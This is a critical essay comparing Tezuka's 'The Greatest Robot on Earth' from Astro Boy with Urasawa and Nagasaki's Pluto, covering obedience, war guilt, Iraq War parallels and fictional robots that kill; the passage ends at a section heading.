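# Osamu Tezuka's "The Greatest Robot on Earth" and Naoki Urasawa's Pluto

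## Tezuka's 1964 story: a robot ordered to destroy

"The Greatest Robot on Earth" is a 178-page story in *Astro Boy* (*Mighty Atom* in Japan), the manga about a boy robot that Osamu Tezuka drew from 1952 to 1968. It ran in a boys' magazine from June 1964 to January 1965. In the story, a deposed ruler sends a robot named Pluto to destroy the world's seven strongest robots, including Atom, the hero of the series. The manga artist Naoki Urasawa read it when he was four. In 2003 he and his co-writer Takashi Nagasaki began retelling it as a murder mystery, *Pluto*, which ran until 2009 and became a Netflix anime in 2023.

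Tezuka (1928–1989) qualified as a doctor but chose comics instead, and drew about 150,000 pages of them. At sixteen he worked in an army arsenal in Osaka, where his superiors punished him for drawing on the job by sending him up a watchtower to look out for American bombers. *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu* (2010) quotes his account of one raid, in which a bomb struck the roof two metres below him and killed the people in the shelter underneath. "I tumbled down the watchtower, screaming as if I had gone mad," he wrote. During the occupation, an American soldier beat him when he tried to stop the man tearing up one of his pictures. The essay treats reconciliation as the core theme of *Astro Boy* throughout, first between humans and aliens who look almost exactly like them, and later between humans and robots.

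Atom began as a replacement for a dead child. Tenma, the head of Japan's Ministry of Science, lost his son Tobio in a car accident and used the ministry's resources to build a robot that looked like the boy. For a while this consoled him. But the robot did not grow, and when Tenma came to see that it was not Tobio, he sold it to a circus. Ochanomizu, a kinder scientist who took over the ministry, found Atom performing there and took him in. He sent Atom to school and gave him a family, including a younger sister, Uran.

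Robots in this world have feelings (Tezuka's editor had asked for a hero who could cry, laugh and get angry for justice) and limited rights, which they owe largely to Ochanomizu's campaigning. Robot law forbids them to harm humans but does not protect robots. All seven of Pluto's targets are robots, so in principle he can destroy them all without breaking the law.

### The tournament

The deposed ruler is a sultan, Chochi Chochi Ababa III, who still wants to be master of something. In *Astro Boy 3 by Osamu Tezuka*, a review of the English edition, Smith (2009) describes his motive as a "vicarious power fix", which seems about right. The sultan wants to own the king of the robots, so Abullah, a scientist who hides behind a mask, builds him Pluto, a huge black machine with horns who can claim the title once he has destroyed the seven great robots.

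Pluto quickly destroys Mont Blanc, a gentle robot from Switzerland. An early attack on Atom ends in a draw, because Atom outmanoeuvres Pluto and Pluto withdraws to reconsider. Pluto then destroys the others one after another, including North No. 2, a six-armed robot from Scotland. Brando, a Turkish wrestler, wants revenge for his friend Mont Blanc and damages Pluto before losing. Gesicht is a German police detective with a gold-coloured body made of a special alloy, zeronium, and Pluto pulls him in two on his horns. Hercules, a Greek gladiator, accepts Pluto's challenge although Epsilon, who becomes Pluto's sixth victim, begs him not to.

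Baba (2007), writing about robots in Japanese fiction, calls this the most popular of all the *Astro Boy* stories and its plot "tournament-like". Comics Review's *Astro Boy volume 3* says Tezuka often mentioned how stifling he found boys' comics, where he had to stop a story at intervals to give the audience its fight. Yet in his introduction to this story, Smith reports, he remembered drawing it at a time when he was really enjoying his work. The two remarks are reasonably compatible, because the fights here are the plot rather than interruptions to it, and Tezuka could concentrate on who was fighting.

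Tezuka spends much of the story on Pluto. At one point Atom's sister Uran, who has half his strength, goes to meet Pluto pretending to be Atom, and she and Pluto become friends. Pluto asks how she is getting on and lets her cover his chest with her favourite stickers.

Atom, meanwhile, repeatedly tries and fails to help the other targets. He decides that he needs a million horsepower, ten times what he has, to match Pluto. Ochanomizu, who brought him up, refuses to do the work and keeps telling him that a great robot is one that helps people, regardless of its horsepower. So Atom turns to Tenma, the father who sold him, and Tenma agrees. In another *Astro Boy* adventure, Tenma covers his face when he helps Atom and won't tell him who he is, but here, as Astro Boy Online's *volume 9* points out, he lets Atom see him.

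Epsilon is the last to fall before the final fight. He comes from Australia, runs on sunlight and looks after children, who love him. Eisenbeis, in *From Astro Boy to Pluto*, describes him as struggling with whether it would be right to kill Pluto by underhanded means rather than in a fair fight. Pluto fights him in a thunderstorm, when clouds have cut off Epsilon's power. Smith singles out the panel after Epsilon's defeat, in which his hands still hold a child who had wandered too close.

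That leaves Atom. He and Pluto meet for the last time at a volcano, and Atom persuades Pluto to help him head off an eruption. Then Pluto's maker brings out a second robot, Bora, who has two million horsepower. Atom and Pluto fight Bora together, and Pluto destroys him at the cost of his own life, saving Atom. There is one more turn. Abullah has been going about under a second name, Goji, and behind both names, according to Astro Boy Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, stands a single robot. (Urasawa does something much stranger with him.)

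### What "must" means

"I have no hatred of you," Pluto tells the second robot he fights. He explains that his master has ordered him to destroy it and that he must obey. Reviewers of the manga agree that Pluto feels no hatred, but they disagree about whether he has to obey.

According to Woodrow Phoenix, Pluto gets no pleasure from killing and does decent things to make up for it, but he has no choice because his programming demands that he carry on. In Comics Review's account, he challenges that programming and develops a conscience. TV Tropes' *Characters* falls between the two, describing a Pluto who has no particular enthusiasm for the job but feels it is the only thing he can do. When Pluto explains himself, he talks about a master and an order and says nothing about how he works inside.

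How Pluto could be stopped depends on which of these explanations is right. If his programming settles everything, his courtesy to his victims is just an odd feature of the weapon, and the only remedy is to smash or rewire him. If he obeys because he believes he owes obedience, someone could argue him out of it. If he fights because he thinks he is good for nothing else, someone could show him something else to do.

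The volcano scene counts against the strict form of Phoenix's reading, because Atom persuades Pluto there by talking to him. In another *Astro Boy* story, a villain controls a robot Cleopatra through an apparatus attached to her electronic brain. Tenma removes the apparatus and then tells her that it is right to disobey her maker when she can tell that what he says is wrong, and later she does. Pluto needs only the persuasion. It probably helps that Atom has a job that needs doing, which gives Pluto a use for his great strength.

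It is less clear how much Pluto's change of heart proves. When he stops an eruption, he departs from his orders but doesn't exactly refuse them. Destroying Bora is, read literally, what he was made to do, since Bora is a powerful robot and a rival for the title. The better evidence is that Pluto dies saving Atom, the last robot left on the list.

Pluto's good manners have limits. TV Tropes describes him as pleasant to anyone who is neither a target nor "a means to get at them". The second exception applies to Ochanomizu, who is not a target himself. In the plot outline in ComicsAlliance's *Splitting The Atom*, his kidnapping draws Atom into the conflict. Pluto bears his victims no malice, but for most of the story this does not save them, and he kills six robots.

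Boys reading manga at the time also knew a simpler kind of robot, the giant hero of *Tetsujin 28* (*Gigantor* in English), who obeys whoever controls him. *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu* contrasts him with Atom, who thinks for himself and often cannot decide whose side to take, and adds that a robot like Gigantor can switch from hero to villain when someone else takes control of him. Pluto is somebody's property, like Gigantor, but has something close to Atom's inner life, so he can dislike what his owner does with him. Much of the story's sadness comes from this combination.

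### Owner, builder, machine

Eisenbeis calls Pluto "largely innocent" and says the true evil is the man who used him to feed his ego. Publishers Weekly's *ASTRO BOY* (2002) similarly describes all the robots in the story as loyal and therefore at the mercy of greedy human makers. Tezuka's Sultan has no quarrel with any of the seven robots. He only wants to be able to boast, and that pettiness is part of what makes him blameworthy. TV Tropes notes that later versions tend to give Pluto's owner a darker and weightier motive. This makes him somewhat easier to excuse, because he is acting for a cause.

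The Sultan fits the description of a greedy human who has loyal robots made, but Abullah, who built Pluto, turns out to be a robot too. Abullah can defend building Pluto the way Pluto defends himself, by saying that a man wanted it done. That defense is harder to make for Bora, because the Sultan already had Pluto as his champion when Abullah brought out this second robot, which was twice as strong as Atom and ended up killing Pluto. So the story does not divide neatly into guilty humans and innocent machines, although people often remember it that way.

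"Largely innocent" describes a machine that cannot help what it does better than it describes Pluto, who has a conscience. Someone who begins to see that his orders are wrong and carries them out anyway is partly at fault. Phoenix's own detail suggests this too, since if Pluto does good deeds to make up for the destruction, he must regard it as in some way his. Smith thinks Pluto finally achieves greatness when he agrees to help at the volcano. Tezuka seems to share this generous verdict, but it only makes sense if Pluto could have continued the destruction instead.

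The Sultan is still mainly responsible, since there would have been no deaths without his order. His order explains what Pluto did but doesn't fully excuse it, and Tezuka has Pluto die for his share of the blame.

### A million horsepower

The Japan Times' *New take on an old tale* says Tezuka's message is that true strength has nothing to do with horsepower. Most people who write about the story say something similar, and Ochanomizu says it repeatedly in the story. Eisenbeis adds that Atom's kindness and nobility save the day, rather than his strength and special abilities.

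Atom's upgrade is hard to reconcile with the usual moral that horsepower is irrelevant. His guardian refuses on principle to upgrade him, so Atom goes to someone else, comes back ten times as strong, and only then persuades Pluto. If Tezuka had wanted to teach that moral, the obvious way was to have Atom turn the upgrade down or regret accepting it. A short introduction for readers from Wellington City Libraries is closer to the plot. It says Atom had to increase his power to match Pluto and also learn to reason with him.

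Atom might have managed this at a hundred thousand horsepower, since he survived the first fight at that strength by being cleverer than Pluto. But Epsilon is as kind as anyone in the story and has scruples about fighting fair, and his kindness doesn't stop Pluto from destroying him as soon as the sun goes in. The extra power probably kept Atom in the fight long enough for the conversation to happen.

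The story's horsepower figures do support a weaker version of the moral. Atom has 100,000 horsepower, and Pluto far outclasses him. Tenma raises Atom to 1,000,000, but then Bora appears with 2,000,000, the most of any robot in the story, and still loses. Publishers Weekly's reviewer, who sees a Cold War imagination at work in the series, says that the threat of an arms race haunts this story, and Atom takes full part in that race. A robot that is the greatest by horsepower keeps the title only until somebody builds a more powerful one, which is a better argument for Ochanomizu's position than most of what he tells Atom.

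The upgrade still bothers people who know the story well. In *Ani-Gamers Podcast #028a*, Minto, the story's English translator Frederik Schodt and the reviewer Ed Sizemore spent almost 26 of the episode's 37 minutes discussing Atom's decision. Minto then compared Ochanomizu and Tenma to an angel and a devil on Atom's shoulders, while Sizemore suggested yin and yang. Sizemore's comparison fits the plot better, because at the volcano Atom needs both what Tenma gave him and what Ochanomizu taught him.

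### Three other endings

Summaries of the story often disagree about how it ends, mainly because of the anime versions. Three television series called *Astro Boy* have each adapted it over two episodes, and Eisenbeis finds a different ending in each.

The 1963 series copies the manga frame for frame in places, but it makes the Sultan a comic figure who suffers minor pratfalls. It also drops the upgrade and Epsilon's scruples. The first episode ends happily, with Pluto saving Atom's life. In the second, Atom and Epsilon try to talk Pluto and his master down, fail, and reluctantly join forces against Pluto. Pluto dies because he cannot escape his programming, and the lesson for children is that fighting brings only sorrow and that there is always someone stronger. Phoenix's strict "must" is true of this version, so Pluto bears almost no blame, but nobody can reason with him.

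In the 1980 series Pluto is only another casualty, killed easily by Bora, whereas in the manga he dies making amends. Atom never receives his upgrade, so Bora is nominally twenty times as powerful, and Atom wins by outthinking him. The saying about true strength and horsepower fits this version much better than it fits the manga. Ochanomizu explains afterwards that those with power always want to show it off and will eventually destroy themselves with it, though he believes that humans and robots can get past this together. This version therefore blames the powerful in general rather than one vain man.

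The 2003 series removes the Sultan and puts Tenma behind the attacks. He believes that robots will inevitably surpass humans, and he wants a robot king to rule over them, preferably Atom but otherwise Pluto. (According to Eisenbeis, Tenma builds Pluto himself. TV Tropes mentions a robot called Shadow, whom Tenma made to construct strong opponents for Atom.) This Pluto fights to learn, and Atom, Uran and the robots he defeats teach him friendship and the wish to protect others. He dies stopping an evil copy of himself that has none of those feelings. Eisenbeis sees the series as reinforcing Tezuka's idea that the evil lies with whoever gives Pluto his orders. It does, but it also relies on a second, worse Pluto to make the first one look good.

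## Urasawa's retelling: robots sent to war

Urasawa doesn't think the 1964 story was ever really for children. He has described it as a story "about the emptiness of war", and says that even as a small child he felt he was hearing something meant for adults. Popverse's *Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy is much darker* quotes him calling the idea of a light-hearted Tezuka "a common misconception", which he puts down to decades of wholesome adaptations. When he reread the story as an adult, he found that some of the scenes he remembered weren't in it.

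Nagasaki came to a similar view. According to The Comics Journal's *Watching Pluto*, he concludes in a postscript to the last volume that Tezuka's point was less Atom's strength than his being the first robot to understand that war is meaningless. But Thompson (2012), in *Jason Thompson's House of 1000 Manga*, cites another remark from the same postscript, that Tezuka wanted more fighting in *Astro Boy* so that it could compete with *Tetsujin 28*. The meaninglessness of war is probably more what Urasawa and Nagasaki took from the story than what Tezuka set out to draw.

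They first had in mind a short piece for Atom's fictional birthday, 7 April 2003. Tezuka's son Macoto Tezka turned them down because a new television series and other events were already on the way and he didn't want to seem to be cashing in. Urasawa asked for a meeting and brought sketches to it on 28 March 2003. Tezka agreed on condition that Urasawa work in his own style and not imitate Tezuka's. The short piece grew to 65 chapters in eight volumes. Burnham (2021), in *Pluto*, dates the chapters from September 2003 to April 2009. The 2023 anime has eight episodes of about an hour, one for each volume, and changes very little.

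Urasawa's most visible change is to make Gesicht the hero. In Tezuka's version, Pluto tears the detective apart within ten pages of his first appearance, as The Comics Journal's *Pluto and Doubling* points out. Urasawa gives him a wife, nightmares and a murder case that leads back to a war.

### Robots of mass destruction

The 39th Central Asian War is over before the story opens. It began when the United States of Thracia, the world's leading power, accused King Darius XIV of Persia of planning to conquer the region with an army of robots. A team of scientists, the Bora Survey Group, went to Persia for the United Nations to look for "robots of mass destruction". Its members included Ochanomizu, the robot rights campaigner Bernard Lanke, and Junichiro Tasaki, who created robot law. Beneath the king's palace they found a graveyard of broken robots, but no weapons.

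Thracia and its allies invaded anyway. Five of the seven great robots fought for them and destroyed thousands of Persian robots. Atom went as a peace ambassador, and Epsilon refused to take part.

Years later (seven, according to Baron's *Pluto Shouldn't Still Be This Relevant*), someone starts killing the great robots and the inspectors, leaving a pair of makeshift horns beside each victim's head. Gesicht eventually traces the killings to Abullah, the Persian scientist who built Pluto. Abullah lost his family in the invasion and wants revenge.

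SF Encyclopedia's *Pluto* gives an innocent explanation for the broken robots under the palace. Darius wanted to make the desert fertile and asked Abullah for Bora, a giant robot that could transform the land. The wrecks were failed attempts to build it. Partway through the anime, Loveridge had wondered in *Pluto Episode 2* whether Pluto came out of that pit, which would have made Persia a real threat and the comparison with Iraq "a bit dicey".

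Pluto is a product of the invasion, so Thracia's charge was false when Thracia made it. Bora is a harder case. The inspectors were right that Persia had no weapon, but Persia was working on something that could become one, because a machine that can remake a desert can also set off a volcano. After the war, Abullah tries to use Bora that way because of the invasion.

Thracia did not object to powerful robots as such, since it sent some of the most powerful in the world into Persia. In her review of *Pluto Episodes 4-5*, Loveridge notes that it also keeps asking Ochanomizu to help with its own new robot weapons. Thracia's president, Alexander, regards the seven great robots as foreign weapons of mass destruction, so by his own definition the robots of mass destruction in Persia were the ones the invaders brought.

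### Thracia and Iraq

Urasawa showed Tezka his sketches eight days after the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. Almost everyone who writes about *Pluto* mentions its resemblance to the war, and Farris and Jones (2023), in *PLUTO is a Masterclass in Anime Reimaginings*, like the series partly for its bluntness. But Urasawa never mentions Iraq in the story, and some parallels are much stronger than others. ArtReview's *Robot Rights and Android Dreams* also finds parallels in British politics, while readers at Reverse Thieves' *June's Final Denouement* (2010) argued over how closely Urasawa meant the story to match real events.

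| In *Pluto* | In the Iraq War | Basis for the parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thracia accuses Persia of having "robots of mass destruction" | The US accused Iraq of having weapons of mass destruction | In the text, almost word for word |
| International inspectors find no weapons | UN inspectors found no stockpiles in the months before the invasion | In the text; Loveridge suggests the real agencies UNSCOM and UNMOVIC |
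| Thracia invades, telling its robots that they will free others from oppression | The US-led coalition promised to free the Iraqis | In the text |
| Darius is in prison, facing war crimes charges | Saddam Hussein went to prison and stood trial | Darius's fate is in the text; Thompson and Baron identify him with Saddam |
| President Alexander | George W. Bush | Baron sees a look-alike; a commenter at Reverse Thieves sees no particular resemblance |
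| Someone murders the inspectors | David Kelly, a British weapons expert, killed himself in 2003 | ArtReview's inference |

The last parallel is the weakest, since Abullah has the inspectors killed out of revenge, while Kelly died by suicide during a political row. Of Loveridge's two agencies, UNMOVIC is the better match, because UNSCOM, which worked in Iraq in the 1990s, did find chemical weapons and oversaw their destruction.

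### The soldiers

Officially, the robot soldiers fought only other robots, so they didn't break robot law. Thompson questions this, asking whether their bombing killed people anyway.

In a flashback that Baron describes, Urasawa shows Gesicht hunting terrorists when he finds a father in a bombed-out house, grieving for his dead children. "Is killing children your idea of justice?" the man shouts, and demands to know whether Gesicht has any humanity. Gesicht can only reply, "I am a robot." This is correct as a statement of the law, since a robot soldier isn't supposed to be able to kill a child. But it doesn't help the father, because Gesicht was serving with the army responsible for the bombing, whether or not he dropped the bomb himself.

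Mont Blanc, who is little more than the gentle first victim in Tezuka's story, starts to doubt the war while he is still in it. "We came here for a just cause, didn't we?" he asks, as the robots pile up the bodies of other robots. Atom's job is to make the war look better. The army puts him on a tank and drives him through the ruined streets, and Loveridge likens him to a "war-friendly Shirley Temple".

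North No. 2 tries to leave the war behind by becoming a butler. His new employer, Paul Duncan, is a blind composer who hates machines so much that he won't have artificial eyes. Lost in Anime's *First Impressions Pluto* (2023) says North destroyed thousands of his own kind in battle, and Duncan despises him for it. North says he spent the war as butler to the British commander-in-chief. When Duncan asks over dinner how many he killed, North answers that he cannot kill humans, according to The Review Geek's *Pluto S1E1 Review*. Gesicht gives much the same answer, but in North's case it looks like an evasion because he doesn't mention robots.

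North wants to learn the piano. Duncan believes that anything a robot creates must be fake and orders him away from the instrument, but North keeps coming back to it. He also helps Duncan correct a false memory of his mother. Then Pluto draws North into a fight and destroys him, leaving the blind Duncan alone. Anime News Network rightly calls the bitter old man and the artistic robot well-trodden ground for science fiction, but the war complicates their relationship. Duncan's contempt for robot art is prejudice, but he also objects to North's part in the war, and North does have to answer for destroying thousands of other robots.

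After the war, Hercules and Brando became professional fighters in a sport called pankration. Hercules tells Gesicht that he learned the "intent to kill" when he saw the mountains of robot corpses. According to Baba, finding this intent in himself made Hercules feel sympathy for others, so he could no longer destroy his opponents. Hercules asks, "Don't you think we are evolving?"

In this odd sort of evolution, a robot has to take part in a massacre before he can see what is wrong with it, and the change doesn't last. Brando, who has a robot wife and adopted human children, breaks a promise to the children and lies to his wife to go and fight Pluto. As he dies, he tries to send the others details of his attacker, but his thoughts keep going to his family. His friend Hercules spends all his money on the search for Brando's body, but the searchers find only the arms, set up on a rock like horns.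 According to Loveridge, Hercules hadn't understood hatred during the war, but he gets to know it now. He goes after Pluto to avenge Brando and loses, driven by the same capacity for feeling that had stopped him from destroying strangers.

Epsilon is the only one of the seven who refused to go to war. He runs a home for war orphans, and a woman who works there says he is like the sun to them. Unlike Tezuka's Epsilon, he beats Pluto in their first fight, then spares him. Burnham writes that in the second fight, Pluto begs Epsilon to kill him, and Epsilon hesitates and dies. Anime Rants' *Pluto* (2023) attributes the hesitation to an image that enters Epsilon's mind of Pluto's real self crying in a field of flowers.

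That real self is Sahad, a robot whom Abullah treats as a son. Sahad worked on ways to grow crops in the Persian desert, and the work was going fairly well until the invasion killed the new plants. He came home from the Netherlands after hearing that Abullah had died, but Abullah was apparently alive and put Sahad's mind into Pluto's body.

Sahad remains a gardener throughout. He takes over an empty robot body and lives homeless in a Tokyo park, where he paints flowers, makes real ones grow, and is befriended by Atom's sister Uran. Tezuka's Pluto was built to fight, whereas Sahad is more like a soldier drafted by his own father, and by the end he would rather die than go on. According to Anime Rants, he defies Abullah a little and so isn't quite a puppet, but he bears much less of the blame than the 1964 Pluto.

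Epsilon's mercy looks like a fatal mistake at the time, but it lets Pluto live long enough to stop an eruption that would have killed most of humanity. Epsilon couldn't have known this, and one can fairly complain that Urasawa arranges the plot to reward him. Still, it is striking that Urasawa makes so many lives depend on the conscientious objector's decision.

### The teddy bear

President Alexander takes advice from Dr. Roosevelt, a supercomputer that cannot move and speaks through a teddy bear in a bow tie. According to SF Encyclopedia, the two have different aims. Alexander started the war to strengthen Thracia's dominance. He wants the seven great robots destroyed because they belong to other countries, and Pluto is destroying them for him. Dr. Roosevelt wants Abullah's eruption to go ahead, even though it would happen under Thracia, because it would wipe out organic life and leave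 the world to robots.

The computer nearly succeeds, but Atom and Pluto prevent the eruption. Brau 1589, a robot imprisoned for killing a human, then escapes and destroys Dr. Roosevelt. SF Encyclopedia finds this convenient and a little implausible, which seems fair, since Brau 1589 barely functions and, as TV Tropes notes, has a giant spear stuck in him.

Reverse Thieves traces every disaster in the story to Dr. Roosevelt, a computer that belongs to Thracia and has an American president's name, and concludes that America is the villain. But if a machine secretly ran everything, Thracia's human leaders would be its dupes and so less to blame. TV Tropes leans toward that reading by listing Alexander as a president in name only. SF Encyclopedia's account works better as a criticism of the war, because in it Alexander wanted to invade for his own reasons and Dr. Roosevelt had a use for the war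 he started.

### Real military robots

In 2007, while the manga was still running, Baba argued that robots are nearly ideal weapons. To hit a target on a changing battlefield, a weapon has to judge the situation, choose the most efficient option and maintain itself. Baba wrote that the United States had been developing an army of autonomous robots since the attacks of September 2001, and that soldiers indifferent to danger would suit guerrilla war especially well. On this reading, *Pluto* shows what wars will look like in the near future.

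Urasawa's robots, however, are not ideal weapons in this sense. They have nightmares and question the mission, and one refuses to go. An army that could choose its robots' traits would not give them nightmares or the capacity to object.

Baba's partial answer is that machines may need to feel something like pain, because a robot that doesn't will walk into danger and destroy itself. The idea has a precedent in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave us the word "robot" and whose robots say that fear and pain turned them into different beings. But a robot could register damage to its own arm without caring about the robots it has destroyed. That kind of pain would make it a more durable weapon, but would not be nearly enough to explain Hercules's change of heart.

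Critics of the anime have mostly noticed this gap. Baron (2023) says armies are already using AI, but that the programs "won't be feeling Gesicht's remorse any time soon". *Watching Pluto* calls the anime a story of yesteryear, partly because its robots understand suffering and real ones don't.

Other readings don't depend on the technology. The Conversation treats the anime as a story about exploitation, in which humans rely on robots as nannies, butlers and detectives but keep them as second-class citizens. The war fits this reading well, since the great robots do the fighting in a quarrel between human rulers. The Indonesian essay *Agitasi Sebelum Invasi* (Jawa Pos, 2026) reads *Pluto* as a study of propaganda. It argues that wars begin long before the first shot, when leaders make war seem reasonable by creating an enemy, and its real examples include Iraq and the Rwandan genocide. Mont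 Blanc's story supports this reading, because he believed he was going to Persia to liberate robots.

### Is it one-sided?

Frank, a commenter on the blog Reverse Thieves, had no problem with the criticism of Bush but was bothered by Darius, who seems only to want a green and productive country. If Darius represents Saddam, Frank argued, Urasawa has whitewashed a ruler responsible for real atrocities. Narutaki, one of the blog's writers, hadn't thought of this but saw what he meant. Earlier commenters had defended *Pluto* as an attack on American foreign policy rather than on Americans, which is reasonable but doesn't address the point about Darius.

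Thompson has nearly the opposite complaint. He finds the Iraq material heavy-handed and predictable but also too timid, because the soldiers all feel guilty and the terrorists are bad too. He points out that Tezuka was much bolder. In a 1967 *Astro Boy* story, written during the Vietnam War, Atom sacrifices himself to protect Vietnamese villagers from bombers, and Tezuka says outright that the bombers are American.

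Frank is at least partly right, because anyone who took *Pluto* as a guide to Iraq would think much too well of its government. SF Encyclopedia calls Darius a dictator and *Pluto and Doubling* calls him despotic, but the only policy either describes is his attempt to make the desert bloom. Saddam Hussein used chemical weapons on Iraqi Kurds.

Urasawa also shows Persians doing wrong after the invasion. Darius wants revenge as badly as Abullah does, and a video links him to the murders of the inspectors, who had told the truth about his country. Abullah is the stronger example, because he has suffered more than almost anyone in the story. He turns a robot who loved flowers into a killer, then sets out to destroy most of the life on Earth, including whatever is left of Persia. *Pluto and Doubling* describes Urasawa as furious about American imperialism, but it also presents Abullah as showing,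 more broadly, that suffering can make a person monstrous.

The story is one-sided about who started the war, which is justified because the charge against Persia was false. It is more even-handed about what people do afterwards. When Netflix announced the anime, Nagasaki said that *Pluto* is more than an anti-war work because it "reminds us that there is suffering on both sides". Abullah also causes a great deal of suffering, so this description is a little too gentle for him.

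## Gesicht and Brau 1589: robots that have killed humans

Eight years before the murders that open *Pluto*, a robot named Brau 1589 killed a human being. As far as anyone knew, he was the first robot to do so. The authorities keep what is left of him deep in a correctional facility for artificial intelligences in Düsseldorf, behind a barricade and with a spear still through his body. Gesicht goes there early in his investigation to ask what motive a robot could have for murder. (Craig Fischer, who wrote *Pluto and Doubling* for The Comics Journal, likens their talks to Clarice Starling's with Hannibal Lecter.)

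Brau tells Gesicht about Pluto, the Roman god of death, and predicts that six more will be killed, including Gesicht. According to Astro Boy Online's *PLUTO 001*, nobody could find out why Brau killed a human. AnimeManga's profile reports that he calls the killing an execution, which implies a reason, but it describes his reasons as ambiguous. ArtReview suggests that he may have felt something like pleasure, and Comic Pusher calls the killing senseless.

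Examiners found no fault in Brau 1589's artificial intelligence. In a scene quoted in *Futuristic Reflection on the Aftermath of Humanity* (Park, 2019), Atom wonders where the defect was, and Ochanomizu answers, "There was no defect. He was perfect."

Finding a defect in Brau would have been reassuring, because engineers could then have checked every other robot for it. Without one, they can't tell him apart from a robot that will never hurt anybody. TV Tropes says the authorities haven't dismantled him because they are afraid of what it would mean if there were no error, so they keep looking for one. Brau finds their fear funny and mocks the barricade.

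The examiners established only that a robot mind in good working order can kill. Park goes much further, arguing that because humans can kill humans and robots can't, a robot that kills has become human, and the perfect human being is a murderer. This doesn't follow, since most people never kill anyone.

### What Gesicht did

Gesicht, the detective who interviews Brau 1589, has also killed a human, although Brau is supposed to be the only robot that has. The facts are fairly simple in chronological order, but Urasawa reveals them in fragments over several volumes, with the most important near the end.

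Gesicht met a scrap dealer who was about to crush a heap of broken robots. One of them, a child, was still alive, and the dealer offered it to him for 500 Zeus, the local money. Gesicht took the child home, and he and his wife Helena raised it as their son. According to The Review Geek, the boy was called Robita, and Gesicht said while watching him walk that he now understood what it means to be alive.

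Gesicht joined the investigation into a man named Haas, who was abducting and destroying robot children and took Gesicht's son too. According to Comic Pusher, Gesicht had learned of the boy's death only moments before he found Haas. Gesicht shot Haas, who Loveridge points out was unarmed and submitting to arrest, so Gesicht was not defending himself or anyone else.

His employer, Europol, covered up the killing by erasing his memory of it and of his son. It also tampered with Helena's memory and gave the couple a holiday in Spain to remember instead. In the manga, Gesicht's superiors talk about their "huge investment" in him, and Lost in Anime (2023) argues that protecting it was their only motive. Gesicht went back to work, while Brau, who had also killed a human, ended up under a prison with a spear through him. A father who has just lost his child arguably deserves more leniency than a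 killer without a known motive, but Europol doesn't seem to have considered that when it acted to get its best detective back.

### The holiday in Spain

The manga starts with one of Gesicht's nightmares. As Baba describes it, headlights race along a dark expressway, something crashes, blood spatters, and Gesicht wakes. In other dreams, an old man keeps offering him something for 500 Zeus.

Then he tries to book a trip to Japan. The travel agency already has a record of Helena, who has never used it, and of a trip to Japan that the couple cancelled two years earlier. They remember going to Spain, so they get out their photographs. In *Pluto Episode 3*, Loveridge says the sheer number of pictures makes them suspicious, while Baba thinks the pictures are too specific.

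Gesicht asks for a check of his artificial intelligence, which finds nothing wrong. This makes the clean report on Brau less convincing, because someone has certainly altered Gesicht's memory and he still passes. Gesicht's maker, Professor Hoffman, confronts the Europol director, Schelling, about the alteration. Schelling in effect confirms it and tells him to stop asking.

Other robots learn about the killing before Gesicht does. In *Pluto*, a robot can take out its memory chip and let another robot read it. Atom borrows Gesicht's chip to look for clues, then excuses himself to the restroom and cries. Later Gesicht swaps chips with Brau, who immediately recognizes that the memory of a holiday in Spain is false and finds the killing it hides.

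The fragments mislead the audience. Halfway through the anime, Anime Rants (2023) guessed that Gesicht and Helena had accidentally killed a child in a car crash in Japan. While guarding Haas's brother, Gesicht works out that he killed Haas, but his memories of his son return fully only in his last moments.

### A limit or a rule

People in *Pluto* treat the ban on robots harming humans both as a law and as part of a robot's programming. A blurb for one volume, on Margins, cites it as Article 13 of the Robot Laws, which a robot can break. SF Encyclopedia describes the robots as programmed not to harm people. When North No. 2 says over dinner that he cannot kill humans, he means that his programming prevents it.

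Gesicht's crime rules out the strong form of that second meaning. If the ban were a hard limit, it would have stopped him, or the examiners would have found something broken in him or in Brau. A weaker form is still possible. Comic Pusher argues that hatred can break through a robot's programming much as it breaks through a human's scruples about murder. On this account, the ban is built into the robot and holds in ordinary life, but a robot in extreme distress can get past it. That fits Gesicht well, but it fits Brau only if he hated somebody, and there is no evidence that he did.

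Lost in Anime suggests that programming isn't the only thing restraining the great robots, because they love humans more than humans deserve and wouldn't harm them even if they had the choice. If so, the restraint attributed to robot law may actually come from affection. This would also explain why Gesicht's restraint failed with a man who had murdered his child.

Ochanomizu tells Atom that there is only one precedent for a robot committing murder. He doesn't know that Gesicht has also killed a human, because Europol hid the killing to protect an asset. Brau 1589 is a peculiar robot whose crime could be a freak event, but a second killing, by a respected police officer, would have shown everyone that robots can break robot law.

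### Adolf Haas

The dead man's brother, Adolf, belongs to KR, a secret society that wants to abolish robots' legal rights. According to Burnham, Urasawa modelled it on the Ku Klux Klan, with white robes and pointed hoods, and its members assassinated the world's first robot judge.

Adolf's hatred of robots goes back to his father, who lost his job to them and was caught by one when he stole a soccer ball for his two sons. According to TV Tropes, Adolf's brother later killed a robot to steal a tablet computer, which Adolf used to study his way out of poverty. Loveridge grants that Adolf's fears about automation have "a spark of merit", but thinks he blames the wrong party. She compares him to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines when their quarrel was with the factory owners. She considers Adolf's mistake worse because the robots are sentient and have families.

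He is right about his brother, though. A police robot killed the brother while he was surrendering, and the police hid the killing and kept the body for three years. The cover-up gave KR a true story about a killer robot and a lying police force, when it would otherwise have had one about a grieving father and a murderer of children.

KR wants to use that story to ruin Gesicht in the media, but Adolf wants to kill him and obtains an illegal weapon. The other members worry that Adolf's revenge will draw attention to his brother's record, so they decide to get rid of him. Europol assigns Gesicht to guard Adolf and his family. According to J!-ENT's outline of the fifth volume, Adolf still has instructions to kill Gesicht. Lost in Anime comments that Adolf can no longer indulge his hatred.

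Gesicht takes a blast from a cluster cannon while protecting the family. Adolf, in tears, can't understand why Gesicht did it. Gesicht asks him whether human hatred ever disappears, and says he fears himself most, now that he has learned to hate. Adolf doesn't know, but he no longer wants to hate Gesicht.

Anime Rants argues that Gesicht had already answered the question by saving the family: people can overcome a particular hatred but never lose the ability to hate. This seems right, and it makes Gesicht's fear reasonable. He has treated Adolf very well, but he is still capable of killing again.

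### Sparing Pluto

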